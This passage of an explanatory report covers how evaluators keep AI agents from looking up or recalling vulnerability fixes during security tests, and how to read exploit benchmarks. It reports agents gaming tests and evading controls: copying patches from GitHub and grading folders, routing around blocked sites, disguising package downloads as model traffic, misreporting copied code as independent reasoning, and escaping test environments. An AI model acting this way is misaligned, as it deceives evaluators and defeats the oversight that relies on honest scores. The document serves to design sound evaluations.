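| Manuals and release notes | Old versions in the repository, web archives | Many pages have no date |
| Older bug reports and mailing lists | The sites' own records of each message | Later comments and links have to come out |
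| CVE records | The NVD's change history and the dated blocks in each record | The history can be sparse before 2015 |
| Software packages | Registries that list when each version appeared | The agent must not reach newer versions |
| General articles and write-ups of other flaws | Broad crawls of the web | Small blogs may be missing |

The captures also have to be frequent. If a crawler visited the library's bug tracker in November and again in April, an evaluator with a February cutoff would have to use the November copy, and the agent would lose three months of legitimate reports. Even monthly captures could be too far apart for a test of exploit-writing, where the cutoff may have to fall in the few days between an advisory and the first public exploit.

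None of the collections described above was made for security work, so an evaluator would probably have to build one. The code, package and CVE parts look manageable, because those sources already record most of their changes. Blogs and forum discussions are harder, but they contain many of the general techniques that an agent is supposed to be able to look up. A sensible first version could cover a few dozen popular open-source projects, with one large store of general security articles shared among them.

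The agent must also have no other way to reach the web. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays past news to forecasting agents, lets them keep a shell but turns off web search and download commands such as curl. The agents can read only files in their own workspace and in the folders of articles published up to the simulated date.

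## Is turning off the internet enough?

Turning off the internet stops an agent from downloading a fix during a test, but it doesn't remove a fix that is already in the test environment or in the model's memory. Turning it off is also harder than it sounds, because an agent with a shell has many ways to reach the web.

### Four levels of restriction

An evaluator can remove the agent's search tool or shell, limit its network access to an allowlist (the only addresses it may reach), or block network access completely.

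| Restriction | How later information can still reach the agent |
|---|---|
| No search tool | Downloads through the shell, files, memory |
| No search tool or shell | Files, memory, downloads by any other tool that can run code |
| Allowlist | Anything on the listed sites, files, memory |
| No network | Files, memory, search tools that run on the model provider's servers |

Removing the search tool does little by itself. Le and colleagues, whose agent found the official xz patch on the web, normally turn off Claude Code's search and page-fetching tools. But they warn that an agent with a shell can still download pages with curl or use git to fetch newer commits from the project's public repository.

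Removing the shell as well makes some agents worse at the task. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) describes a test on 20 CVEs in which agents could only read, search and edit files and run the project's tests. The author left out the shell to prevent lookups and says this may handicap some models. Two models from the AI company Poolside tried to use a shell anyway in 22 of their 120 runs, sometimes wasting several of the 20 turns in a run. An agent that writes exploits needs a shell even more, because it usually has to run the target program and try inputs on it. Evaluators who test offensive ability will therefore usually have to keep the shell and restrict the network.

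One way is to block particular sites. *VulnBump* (2026), a test of replacing vulnerable components in software projects, blocks GitHub and three services that mirror its files, but leaves the rest of the web open. A persistent agent may get around this. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) report that when Poolside blocked GitHub, agents looked for solutions in web archives, in package registries and on Bitbucket, another code-hosting site. Some of these attempts failed.

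An allowlist is stricter because it blocks everything that the evaluator hasn't approved, but an approved site may still contain the information being withheld. *Permission Denied* (2026) tests coding agents behind an allowlist of 205 domains that programmers often need. The list includes github.com, so an agent could still read the published fixes for many open-source flaws.

Approving a site often gives the agent access to every page on it. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a proxy (a server that passes on the agent's requests) that checks which site a connection goes to but can't read what the connection carries. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026) can also read the address of each page and the type of request. An evaluator with a proxy like that could allow a project's manual and block its recent commits on the same site.

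The agent must also be unable to bypass the proxy. A shell setting often directs programs to the proxy, and *Arctic-SWE* (2026) points out that the model can see this setting and remove it. The evaluator therefore needs a rule in the network itself that blocks all traffic outside the proxy.

An agent can rarely be cut off from the network completely, because most agents have to exchange text with a model that runs on another company's servers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of software repairs and improvements, let the agent reach only the model's address. In one run, Google's Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the model, and the system refused it.

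Even with the test environment's network closed, an agent can receive search results through its connection to the model. Some providers offer a search tool that runs on their own servers, so its traffic never passes through the evaluator's proxy. Dan and colleagues switch off web tools that run outside the environment. *CyberBinGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents turn software patches into exploits, likewise bans the model's built-in search and uses a restrictive proxy.

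### What happens to scores when the network closes

Before Dan and colleagues closed the network, a leading model copied the official solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, so it could apparently do about two thirds of these tasks without copying.

A test by Cursor, which sells a coding agent and trains its own models, had a similar result. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an AI agent review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on the original SWE-Bench Pro. The agent judged that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor removed the code history and limited network access to package registries, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the whole drop came from tasks where the model had retrieved the fix, it could still solve about three quarters of those tasks by itself.

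Chance is unlikely to explain such drops. Dan and colleagues mention another group's repaired version of the benchmark. Blocking leaks in that version turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes.

How often agents look things up varies widely. Opus 4.8 found the fix on the public web in 57% of Cursor's runs, while Claude Opus 5 contacted a code-hosting site in only 5% of Dan and colleagues' runs with an open network. The set-ups differed, and Jain notes that lookups became more common when the prompt included an instruction to work without stopping. An evaluator can't assume a low rate in one test will carry over to another.

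### What 13 benchmarks left open

Few benchmarks have included such restrictions. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets for software repair and found that none enforced network-level isolation. The finding matters most for the five that researchers use with AI agents. Another five came with test environments for older automatic repair tools, and three were collections of data with no environment to isolate.

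| Benchmark used with agents | Network | Code history |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Left to whoever runs the agent | Cleaned for Python tasks, mostly left for others |
| MultiSWE-bench | Left to whoever runs the agent | Full |
| Agentless | No web access in its fixed procedure, but no network block | Partly cleaned |
| SEC-bench | Outgoing connections allowed | Full |
| PatchAgent | No shell or web tool, but no network block | Removed from one copy of the code, left in the copy the agent reads |

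Six of the 13 kept the full code history, including later fixes. Four of these six were made for the older repair tools, so keeping the history was reasonable at the time, but researchers increasingly reuse them with agents.

The survey covers how benchmarks were designed, but anyone who runs one can add their own isolation. Le and colleagues did this in their own tests by connecting each container, the sealed-off environment in which an agent works, to a private network that leads only to the model. If someone switches the web tools back on by mistake, or the agent tries curl, the request can't reach the internet.

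The survey also covers tests of repair, so it doesn't show how common these gaps are in tests of attack. But SEC-bench and PatchAgent use real security flaws, and an agent attacking those flaws could learn as much from the fix as an agent repairing them.

### Packages that contain the fix

Evaluators often keep part of the network open because agents need to install software. CAISI found that installing software was the most common use of the internet in its tests. It now runs coding tests fully offline, but in hacking tests it lets agents install packages and visit approved sites.

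Packages come from registries, public collections of ready-made software such as PyPI for Python. If the tested project is in the registry, the fixed version is usually there too. In CAISI's logs, o3 got some of its newer code from the registry using pip, Python's package installer.

Blocking a project's newest release may not be enough. According to *Avalon-M1*, the public registry for the Go language supplies any later commit of a tested project on request, even one the maintainers never released as a version. Copies of the project under other owners' names are also available.

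Opus 4.8 scored 73.0% when Cursor limited its internet access to an allowlist of package registries. Jain calls the allowlist a "best-effort" control, so some of that score could still come from fixes inside packages, although Jain reports no such case.

Other packages can also contain the fix. Suppose an evaluator considers PyPI safe because the image library from the earlier example isn't in it. A Python package for editing photos may include its own copy of the library, and the package's April release would then contain the March fix. This is an inference from how developers build packages, and nobody seems to have reported an agent getting a fix this way.

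The simplest remedy is to install everything the agent will need and block network access before it starts. The system in *Avalon-M1* can do this by switching to a different set of network rules before the agent's first command. If the evaluator can't predict what the agent will need, a private registry can limit it to package versions released before the cutoff. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that can redirect package requests to internal copies or chosen snapshots.

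A private registry is only safe if someone has removed the later versions. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in JavaScript packages, has its own registry so that old proofs of concept keep working after packages disappear from the public one. The registry stores both the vulnerable and the patched version of each target, so an evaluator who reused it in a zero-day test would have to hide the patched versions.

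### Fixes left in the test environment

An agent with no network access can still find a fix in the project's code history. Le and colleagues show this with bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous code from web pages, in a run where they deliberately left the full history in place. According to the bug description, an earlier problem, number 56, had come back. The agent searched the history for that number, found the commit that fixed the earlier problem, and made almost the same change, line by line. Its repair passed both the proof-of-concept test and the developers' own test.

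Le and colleagues normally delete the repository's history and start a new one with only the vulnerable version. This is safe, but it removes more than an information cutoff requires. The commit that the agent copied was older than the bug it was fixing, so a programmer at the time could have read it too.

Removing only the later commits takes some care, because git can keep them under other branches or tags, the labels that mark releases. Adams and colleagues found that the makers of the SWE-bench Multilingual benchmark had removed the other branches but left tags that might lead to a fix. At Poolside, the score of a model in training rose by about 20% over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, and the team found that the model had been taking solutions from later commits left in the history.

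The PHP case, in which the agent copied the official patch from a grading folder, had a different cause. Le and colleagues had stored the build scripts the agent needed in the same folder as the grader's answer files, and had told the agent to consult that folder. They had also given the agent full administrator rights to avoid installation errors. A settings file in the folder listed the patch's location, its commit number and the address of the bug report. An agent with web access could have used these last two to look up the commit and the report.

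The remedy is to keep the agent's files separate from the answers. Le and colleagues now copy only the files the agent may see to a separate location, run the agent as an ordinary user, and let only the grader read the answers.

Some leftovers are harder to foresee. Endor Labs, which sells software security products, tests coding agents on real projects with a prompt that forbids them to look for the fix in the code history or on the web. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes a run by Claude Opus 4.8 on Mako, a Python package for generating web pages. The test environment contained a second, installed copy of Mako that already had the fix. The agent found this copy and printed the function it was supposed to write. It said that the copy confirmed what it had "reasoned out independently", although the transcript contained no earlier draft or idea. It then reproduced the function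 character for character, including a comment with a bug number.

Software that comes with the environment can also reveal that a fix exists. In one of Jain's examples, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data, but the installed version was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and began to search for the fix. Evaluators could find many leftovers of both kinds by searching the finished environment for other copies of the tested project.

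### Why isolation can't remove memory

In Endor Labs' tests, most of the cheating involved no lookup. Of the 182 cases the company confirmed, it attributed 137 to fixes the models remembered from training and six to files left in the workspace. The other 39 were presumably lookups in the code history or on the web.

In one example from Plone, a website management system, a model reproduced the official fix's rules for which file types a browser may display. It also reproduced the developers' comments, which were not in the task description. In other cases, models wrote CVE numbers that nobody had given them. After Endor Labs accounted for cheating and corrected errors in its scoring, the share of tasks that Opus 4.8 solved securely in Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%.

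The figure of 137 could be too high, because two programmers can independently write similar code, although they are unlikely to write the same long comments. It could also be too low, because a model that remembers only which function was faulty would not produce matching code or comments from that memory. In a zero-day test, the faulty function could be the most useful thing to remember.

Disconnecting a model from the internet can't remove information about vulnerabilities that it memorised in training. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their own closed network has this limit, since it only prevents retrieval during the test.

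Memory probably doesn't explain most of the successes in Le and colleagues' repair tests. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the proof of concept from working on 90.2% of bugs but passed the developers' tests on only 60.7%. If it had mostly been recalling official fixes, it should have done about equally well on both. Some of the fixes that passed the developers' tests could still have come from memory.

The best protection is still to use flaws whose first public trace, not just their CVE record, appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities* uses 20 CVEs, 16 of which became public after March 2026, but it acknowledges that the models may have seen some of the fixes before then.

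Another possibility is to disguise the code so that the model doesn't recognise it. Compagna suggests renaming variables and functions, rearranging files and changing comments, and Endor Labs is exploring this with the makers of its dataset. In a test of exploit-writing, the disguise would also have to leave the flaw just as easy to exploit. That may be difficult because some exploits depend on how the compiled program arranges its memory.

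### Checking that the isolation works

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models it was testing in July 2026 went beyond their test environment and entered another company's systems. The models were looking for test answers, according to Doan and Anderson's *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*. Evaluators therefore have to verify that the isolation works before a test and monitor it while the agent runs.

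Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest telling an agent to cheat and giving it a budget, such as $10,000. If the agent can't break the isolation within that budget, the evaluator can treat the environment as secure enough for the test. They stress that this is no guarantee. A more capable model might still succeed, so evaluators would have to repeat the check for each new model.

They also recommend canaries, random values hidden where an honest agent has no reason to look. If a canary appears in an agent's output, the agent has reached something it shouldn't have, and its score can't be trusted. But a canary can't reveal that an agent read an ordinary public advisory, because the evaluator doesn't control that page. To catch this, evaluators need a log of network requests, kept outside the agent's reach. The system in the *Beam Model Technical Report* records requests separately for each test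 environment. Dan and colleagues also search the transcripts for downloads that returned content.

### What an isolated agent loses

Turning off the internet also removes material the agent should have. In CAISI's hacking tests, agents used the internet legitimately to read software documentation and short reference guides. For cryptography challenges, they looked up numbers in FactorDB, a public database of numbers and their factors. Adams and colleagues add that programmers have good reason to read the source code of other components on GitHub, and that some tasks require downloading something.

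Restricting internet access seems to reduce performance on ordinary software repairs only slightly. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored less than one percentage point lower under Cursor's restrictions on each of two benchmarks, so it can't have relied much on the web for legitimate help. But it could still install packages, and a complete block might have lowered its scores more.

Losing internet access probably hurts offensive work more because that work draws on a wide range of earlier research. The researchers who discovered EntryBleed, for example, could read about earlier attacks of the same kind, but an agent with no network can use only what the model learned about them in training. If the agent fails, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacked the skill or only lacked a manual that any attacker could have read.

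An evaluator can copy manuals and older papers into the test environment, but has to guess which ones the agent will need. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* has a mode that records which requests it would refuse without refusing them. A trial run in this mode, on flaws that are not part of the test, would show what agents try to read and could help the evaluator choose. The list would still be incomplete, since an agent working on a new flaw may need a document that no earlier agent requested.

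## Can tests use vulnerabilities that have no published answer?

An evaluator can choose a task whose answer nobody has published, instead of using filters, frozen snapshots or closed networks to keep an agent away from an existing answer. The agent could then keep its search tool and still look up manuals and older research, which it couldn't do on a closed network. Evaluators have tried four kinds of task, but in some of them an agent can still find most of the answer online.

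| Task | What the agent could still look up | Main cost | What ends its usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently disclosed flaws | The advisory and the patch | Collecting new cases every few months | Newer models, trained on later text |
| Flaws moved or inserted into other code | The original flaw, or a clean copy of the code | Building and checking each case | Publication of the tasks |
| Flaws that nobody knew about | General techniques and similar flaws | Confirming and reporting each find | Disclosure |
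| Private networks | Flaws in the ordinary software they run | Months of building | Models that always succeed, or a published solution |

### Recently disclosed flaws

Security researchers call a flaw an N-day once it has been public for some number of days. *N-Day-Bench*, a monthly test by Winfunc Research, uses only flaws disclosed after the knowledge cutoffs of the models it tests. According to AI Beat (2026), each run scans 1,000 security advisories on GitHub, and in April 2026 only 47 met the quality criteria. Of the five models tested that month, GPT-5.4 scored highest (83.93) and Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest (68.50).

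For each case, one language model reads the advisory and writes an answer key. The model under test then gets 24 steps in a shell to explore the vulnerable code and write a report, which another model grades. The grader considers, for example, whether the report describes the right flaw and how well it traces an attacker's input through the code. The grader chooses the total score itself, so GPT-5.4's score of 83.93 doesn't mean that it found 84% of the flaws. The tested model starts with a hint about where in the code the flaw does its damage, which makes the task easier than a zero-day test.

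Every case in the April run of *N-Day-Bench* used code with a flaw, so the run couldn't show how often models report flaws that don't exist. mufeedvh, who announced the benchmark online for Winfunc, promised to measure this from the next run.

Choosing vulnerabilities by date can stop a model from remembering the answers, but not from searching for them. Every case in Winfunc's test comes from a public advisory, and the fix is usually public too. Winfunc's summary of the set-up says that the tested model never sees the patch, but it doesn't specify whether the shell has network access. If it does, 24 steps could easily be enough to find the patch, since the agent that copied the official xz patch retrieved it with its fourth web fetch. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a week-old patch "provides a roadmap to the bug".

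An evaluator can test an agent on flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, so that the model can't have memorized them, and block network access so that the agent can't look them up. Wang and colleagues came close to this in CyberGym. They gave GPT-4.1 only the code for 142 flaws disclosed after its cutoff, and it reproduced five of them (3.5%), the same rate as on the full set. However, in another of their examples the agent installed a missing program partway through the task, so the test environment may have had some network access. The agent succeeded only five times, so it can't have been looking up fixes very often.

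Test sets of recent flaws go out of date quickly. The flaws in the April run of N-Day-Bench are already too old for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which have later knowledge cutoffs. Evaluators can replace them, but the new flaws may be easier or harder, so scores from different months aren't directly comparable.

A drop in score on newer flaws is hard to interpret. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how far an agent gets in exploiting known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The model scored 39.0% on a version with flaws from the previous three months. Memorised exploits could explain part of the gap, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, for instance because V8's developers have added defences. To measure how much memorisation contributes, an evaluator would need old and new flaws of similar difficulty.

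### Moved and inserted flaws

Evaluators can also make new flaws instead of waiting for them. ZeroDayBench copies flaws from real CVEs into other projects, and agents have to find and repair them. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) lists ZeroDayBench as having 22 tasks in six programming languages, with five levels of information for the agent.

The levels let an evaluator measure how much looking up a flaw would raise an agent's score. Suppose an agent solves 20% of the tasks with no hint and 60% with a description of the flaw. If it found such descriptions on the web during the no-hint test, its score could triple and overstate its ability.

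An agent might recognise a transplanted flaw. For example, if an evaluator copies the image library's March flaw into an audio library, the agent might notice that a function reads a section of the file without checking its length, search for that mistake, and find the March advisory. The advisory would help the agent more with exploiting the flaw than with finding it, because the agent has already found the suspicious function. A published exploit for the image library could show which approach works, although the agent would have to adapt it to audio files. The risk is greater if the evaluator also copies distinctive function names or comments, because the agent can search for those directly.

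The code around the flaw may be a bigger problem. If the evaluator inserts a flaw into a public project, an agent with web access can download the original code and compare the two versions. The differing lines contain the flaw, so the agent can find it even though nobody has published a fix. An agent without web access might still remember the original code and notice the change. Many harmless changes elsewhere in the project would make the comparison less revealing.

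CWE-bench avoids the download by letting agents reach only their model's address. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues built each of its 250 tasks by adding new flaws to a project with a real CVE. The agent gets the code and a description of the threats to the system, and has an hour to find and repair the flaws. To pass, its repair must block the attacks without breaking existing functions. The researchers also checked that the official patch for the old CVE fails, so an agent can't pass by copying or recalling it.

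The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 67.1% of its attempts. An agent can't repair a flaw without finding it, so agents probably find somewhat more flaws than they repair. The score doesn't measure whether the agents could write a working exploit.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues published 100 of the tasks with their solutions and kept the other 150 private. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.2% on the public tasks and 67.0% on the private ones, and the average gap across 11 agents was 2.7 points. The agents were tested before the public tasks came out, so the close match shows only that the two sets are about equally difficult. But if a future model does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, it probably had access to the solutions.

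The public tasks will therefore lose their value as new models train on them, while the private ones can stay useful as long as they are secret. Even private tasks aren't completely secret, because an agent sends the code it reads to the company that runs its model. They also take a lot of work to make. Each CWE-bench task needed working attacks, tests of the project's normal functions, a correct repair and a manual review.

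Code written by a language model would have no public original to compare it with. SecProbe, another recent benchmark, uses such code, but Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues object that this code doesn't resemble real software. Of the eight repair benchmarks they compare, four insert flaws and four use published ones. The four that use published flaws include CyberGym's successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which has 920 flaws from 139 projects and tests agents from discovery to repair. An agent with web access could look for the published fixes.

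### Flaws that nobody knew about

Wang and colleagues' agents found 34 previously unknown flaws, nine of them by accident while trying to reproduce known flaws. In those attempts, the agents produced 759 inputs that crashed the patched versions of the programs. The researchers ran these inputs on the latest versions, where 35 still caused a crash, and traced the crashes to the nine flaws. On average, these nine had been in the code for at least 969 days.

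The other 25 came from a deliberate search. The researchers gave agents the current code of 431 open-source projects without describing any flaws. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed seven new flaws. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes and found 22 new flaws, including four of GPT-4.1's seven.

Finding a new flaw is strong evidence of an agent's ability because the agent can't have copied an advisory or patch that didn't exist. This holds even if the agent had unrestricted web access and nobody knows what its model was trained on. The evaluator should still check for earlier public traces of the flaw. Some new flaws closely resemble old ones. Wang and colleagues found 18 past patches that had not fully fixed the original flaw, and an agent that has read such a patch has a good idea of where to look.

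The same reasoning applies to cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding this attack, so the model could not have looked it up. The result is evidence of what the model and the researcher could do together, which may be more than the model could do alone.

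The number of new flaws an agent finds doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many there were to find. Finding seven would be an excellent result if the code contained eight flaws, but a poor one if it contained 700. A search that finds nothing is just as hard to interpret, since the code may have had no flaws of the kind the agent was looking for.

The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of the total number of flaws. GPT-5 found four of GPT-4.1's seven flaws, or about 57%. If it also found 57% of all the flaws, its 22 finds would imply a total of about 39. But this assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Both models probably found the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, perhaps much too low. Comparing the two models is safer because it doesn't require a total. On the same projects, GPT-5 found about three times as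 many new flaws as GPT-4.1.

Another solution is to count targets instead of flaws. In *MobileCybench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five agents on 13 Android apps. They wrote 495 "probes", programs that check whether an app's security rules still hold after an attack. For example, the Home Assistant app sends the phone's location to a home server, which can unlock the front door when the phone arrives. No other app should be able to change this location, so one probe reads it from the server after the attack and reports a violation if it has changed. One agent discovered that any app on the phone could send Home Assistant a false location. Nobody had reported this flaw before, and it is now listed as CVE-2026-54318.

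Unlike CyberGym's usual check, a probe doesn't need a patched version of the program. It checks only whether the rule was broken, so it can detect an attack through a flaw its developers didn't know about.

The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in the OpenCode harness, broke at least one rule in seven of the 13 apps when it attacked from another app on the same phone. When it attacked from outside with an ordinary user account, it succeeded on two of 12 apps. In both cases it had two attempts per app and no source code. These success rates measure the share of apps the agent broke, not the share of flaws it found. If an agent fails on an app, it may have missed a flaw, or the app may have had none that the probes could detect. The agent may also have refused to attack, as Claude Opus 5 did in 42.4% of its runs.

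Building and running MobileCybench revealed 23 unreported flaws. The apps' maintainers have confirmed 12 and patched seven, and six have CVE numbers. The agents exploited at least 18 of the 23 in the scored runs. However, Zhang and colleagues used trial runs by agents to help choose which rules to check, so the probes may favour flaws that agents tend to find. The agents also often found the same flaws, and three flaws accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs. This supports the suspicion that estimates based on overlap are too low.

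FrontierCyber, a test by the AI security company Irregular, also sets fixed goals on real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. It did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty for a model.

Each new flaw can serve as a test only briefly, because researchers have a duty to report it so that the maintainers can protect users. Delaying the report to prolong the test would leave users exposed. Wang and colleagues keep their proofs of concept private until a patch is available or 90 days have passed. During that time, they could give the flaw to other agents as a task with no published answer. Once the fix is public, the flaw has a published answer, as older flaws do.

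A probe can remain useful after an app's maintainers fix a flaw, because it can still catch other flaws that break the same rule. But Zhang and colleagues spent about 30 hours per app choosing the rules and writing the probes, and someone has to update the probes as the app changes. People must also confirm each new flaw, and AI agents already produce reports faster than maintainers can review them.

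### Networks built in private

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on simulated company networks that it builds itself. These networks exist nowhere else, so an agent can't look up their layout or weaknesses. One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts.

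AISI's hardest network so far is Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this network, unlike the older The Last Ones, has no planned route for the attacker, so there was no official solution to leak. The agents had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give them control of the Windows computers in the research department.

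On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in every completed run. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several conditions that made the task easier than attacking a well-defended company. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI system was watching for attacks and responding to them. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards against helping with attacks.

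A setup error also helped the agents. They were supposed to start outside the company's internal network, without any passwords, but a misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a network once they have some access to its internal systems, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre adds that the test doesn't show whether a model could evade a capable security team.

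The network was built in private, but it ran ordinary Windows systems, which people have published research on attacking for decades. The systems also had no patches from September 2026 or later, so they may have contained flaws that had become public by the time of the test. An agent with web access could have looked up any such flaws and their exploits.

AISI ran the whole test with the internet off, which ruled out such lookups. GPT-6 Astra's training data ends in April, so it can't have included anything published in September. The model could still use what it had learned about older attacks, as a human attacker would. Combining a private network with a closed internet connection makes this evidence stronger, since the private network would not have been enough by itself.

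The closed connection is also safer. In a few runs of an earlier AISI test, agents used their internet access to act against real people. After this incident, AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened its controls on internet access (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

A private network takes a lot of work to build and may not stay useful for long. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. If two models succeed every time, testers can no longer use the success rate to tell which is better, although they can still compare time and cost. AISI has also published a technical report on the test, and later models may learn how to attack this network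 from it.

Secrecy also doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting mistakes in the test itself. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. The router error was not cheating, but it shows that even experts can leave an easier route open without noticing. AISI plans to isolate the next version of Zero Energy more strictly and to test agents from starting positions both outside and inside the network.

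## What does a score show about offensive ability if the agent could search?

If an agent could search the web during a test, its score shows what it can do with everything published by that day, possibly including the answer. The score is good evidence of the agent's ability to attack known flaws. For undiscovered flaws, it gives only a range for that ability, which depends on how many answers the agent looked up.

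### The 2024 dispute over GPT-4

By April 2024, researchers were already arguing about what a score shows if the agent could search. That month, in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested agents on 15 publicly known flaws, mostly in web applications. They gave each agent a description of the flaw and a set of tools. GPT-4, a model long since surpassed, exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) within five tries, and 40% of its tries succeeded. The nine other models exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw (7%).

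GPT-4 exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after its knowledge cutoff in November 2023, so memory can't explain most of the result. But its tools included web search, a browser and a terminal, so it could have looked up information about those flaws.

Security researcher Chris Rohlf objected within days in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), reporting public exploits for 11 of the flaws (not necessarily the same 11). The flaws' NVD entries linked to these exploits, most of which were only a few lines long. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 was probably finding existing code and fitting it together, which is useful automation but doesn't show that it can write exploits. The Register had already reported that the agents could follow links in CVE descriptions. The Stack, a technology news site, covered the criticism and messaged the lead author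 but got no reply.

Rohlf showed that the agent could have copied exploits, but not that it did. Outsiders can't check, because Fang and colleagues didn't publish the agent's transcripts and withheld the prompt at OpenAI's request.

The published numbers give some support to each side. GPT-4 succeeded on 40% of its tries, and it should have done better if copying had been easy. It also failed on Hertzbeat, a monitoring program whose advisory is in Chinese, although Rohlf thought the exploit in that advisory was trivial to extract. Even with an exploit in hand, an agent may have a lot left to do. In one successful attack on a WordPress site, the agent spent 70 of its 100 steps navigating the site.

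The fall from 87% to 7% is harder to interpret. Fang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them, but a description also tells an agent what to search for, so an agent that had been copying would show the same fall. Without descriptions, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five cases, a third of the total, but exploited only one of them. This fits Rohlf's explanation slightly better, although the agent may have used most of its steps finding the flaw.

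A test with the descriptions but no web access would have helped settle the question. Rohlf tried this by hand on one flaw, and GPT-4 failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits include, but one failure is weak evidence about the other 14.

Later results show that language models can write new exploits, which Rohlf also doubted. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan describes two agents that exploited a flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript. No public exploit existed, so the agents had to develop one by reading the code, debugging it and using trial and error.

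### Should search be on or off?

Rohlf argues that search should be off because the test is supposed to measure whether the model can reason its way to an exploit. The opposing argument is that real attackers have the web, so a test without it is unrealistic. CAISI accepts this for some tasks and says full internet access may be the most realistic way to measure the upper limit of what a model can do.

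Each position is right for a different claim. A test of whether an agent can discover unknown flaws must keep it from reading about them, since an attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no advisory to read. Flaws that the agent is the first to find are even better evidence. If the claim is that an agent can quickly exploit known flaws, searching is part of the task. A company that hasn't installed an update is as vulnerable to a copied exploit as to an original one, so an evaluator who counted copying as failure would underestimate the danger.

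The argument from realism doesn't always justify using today's web, though. Attackers who want to strike before users update have only what people have published so far, which may be an advisory and a patch. An agent tested in December 2026 on a flaw from May 2024 can search two and a half years of write-ups, so its score reflects how well it can attack systems that nobody has updated since 2024. To measure how well an agent exploits newly announced flaws, an evaluator needs the web as it was a few days after the announcement.

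For attacks on known flaws, speed and cost matter as well as success rate, because a person could also copy a public exploit. Fang and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 cost $8.80 per successful exploit, compared with $25 for half an hour of an expert's time. They call these estimates rough, and an expert with a ready-made exploit might need much less than half an hour.

### What a description is worth

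CVE-Bench tests both claims on the same 40 flaws. Some of its researchers, including Fang, also worked on the GPT-4 study. With GPT-4o, Zhu and colleagues report success rates of up to 13% in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting, where the agent gets a description of the flaw.

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results for four open-weight models. It also describes tests of a system that rewrites the agent's prompts and tools after each failed round. The table shows the results for Kimi K2.5, the best of the four.

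| Kimi K2.5 on CVE-Bench | Zero-day | One-day |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, on average | 18.3% | 26.1% |
| Up to 16 attempts | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Up to 16 attempts, with the agent rewritten between rounds | 37.5% | 45.0% |

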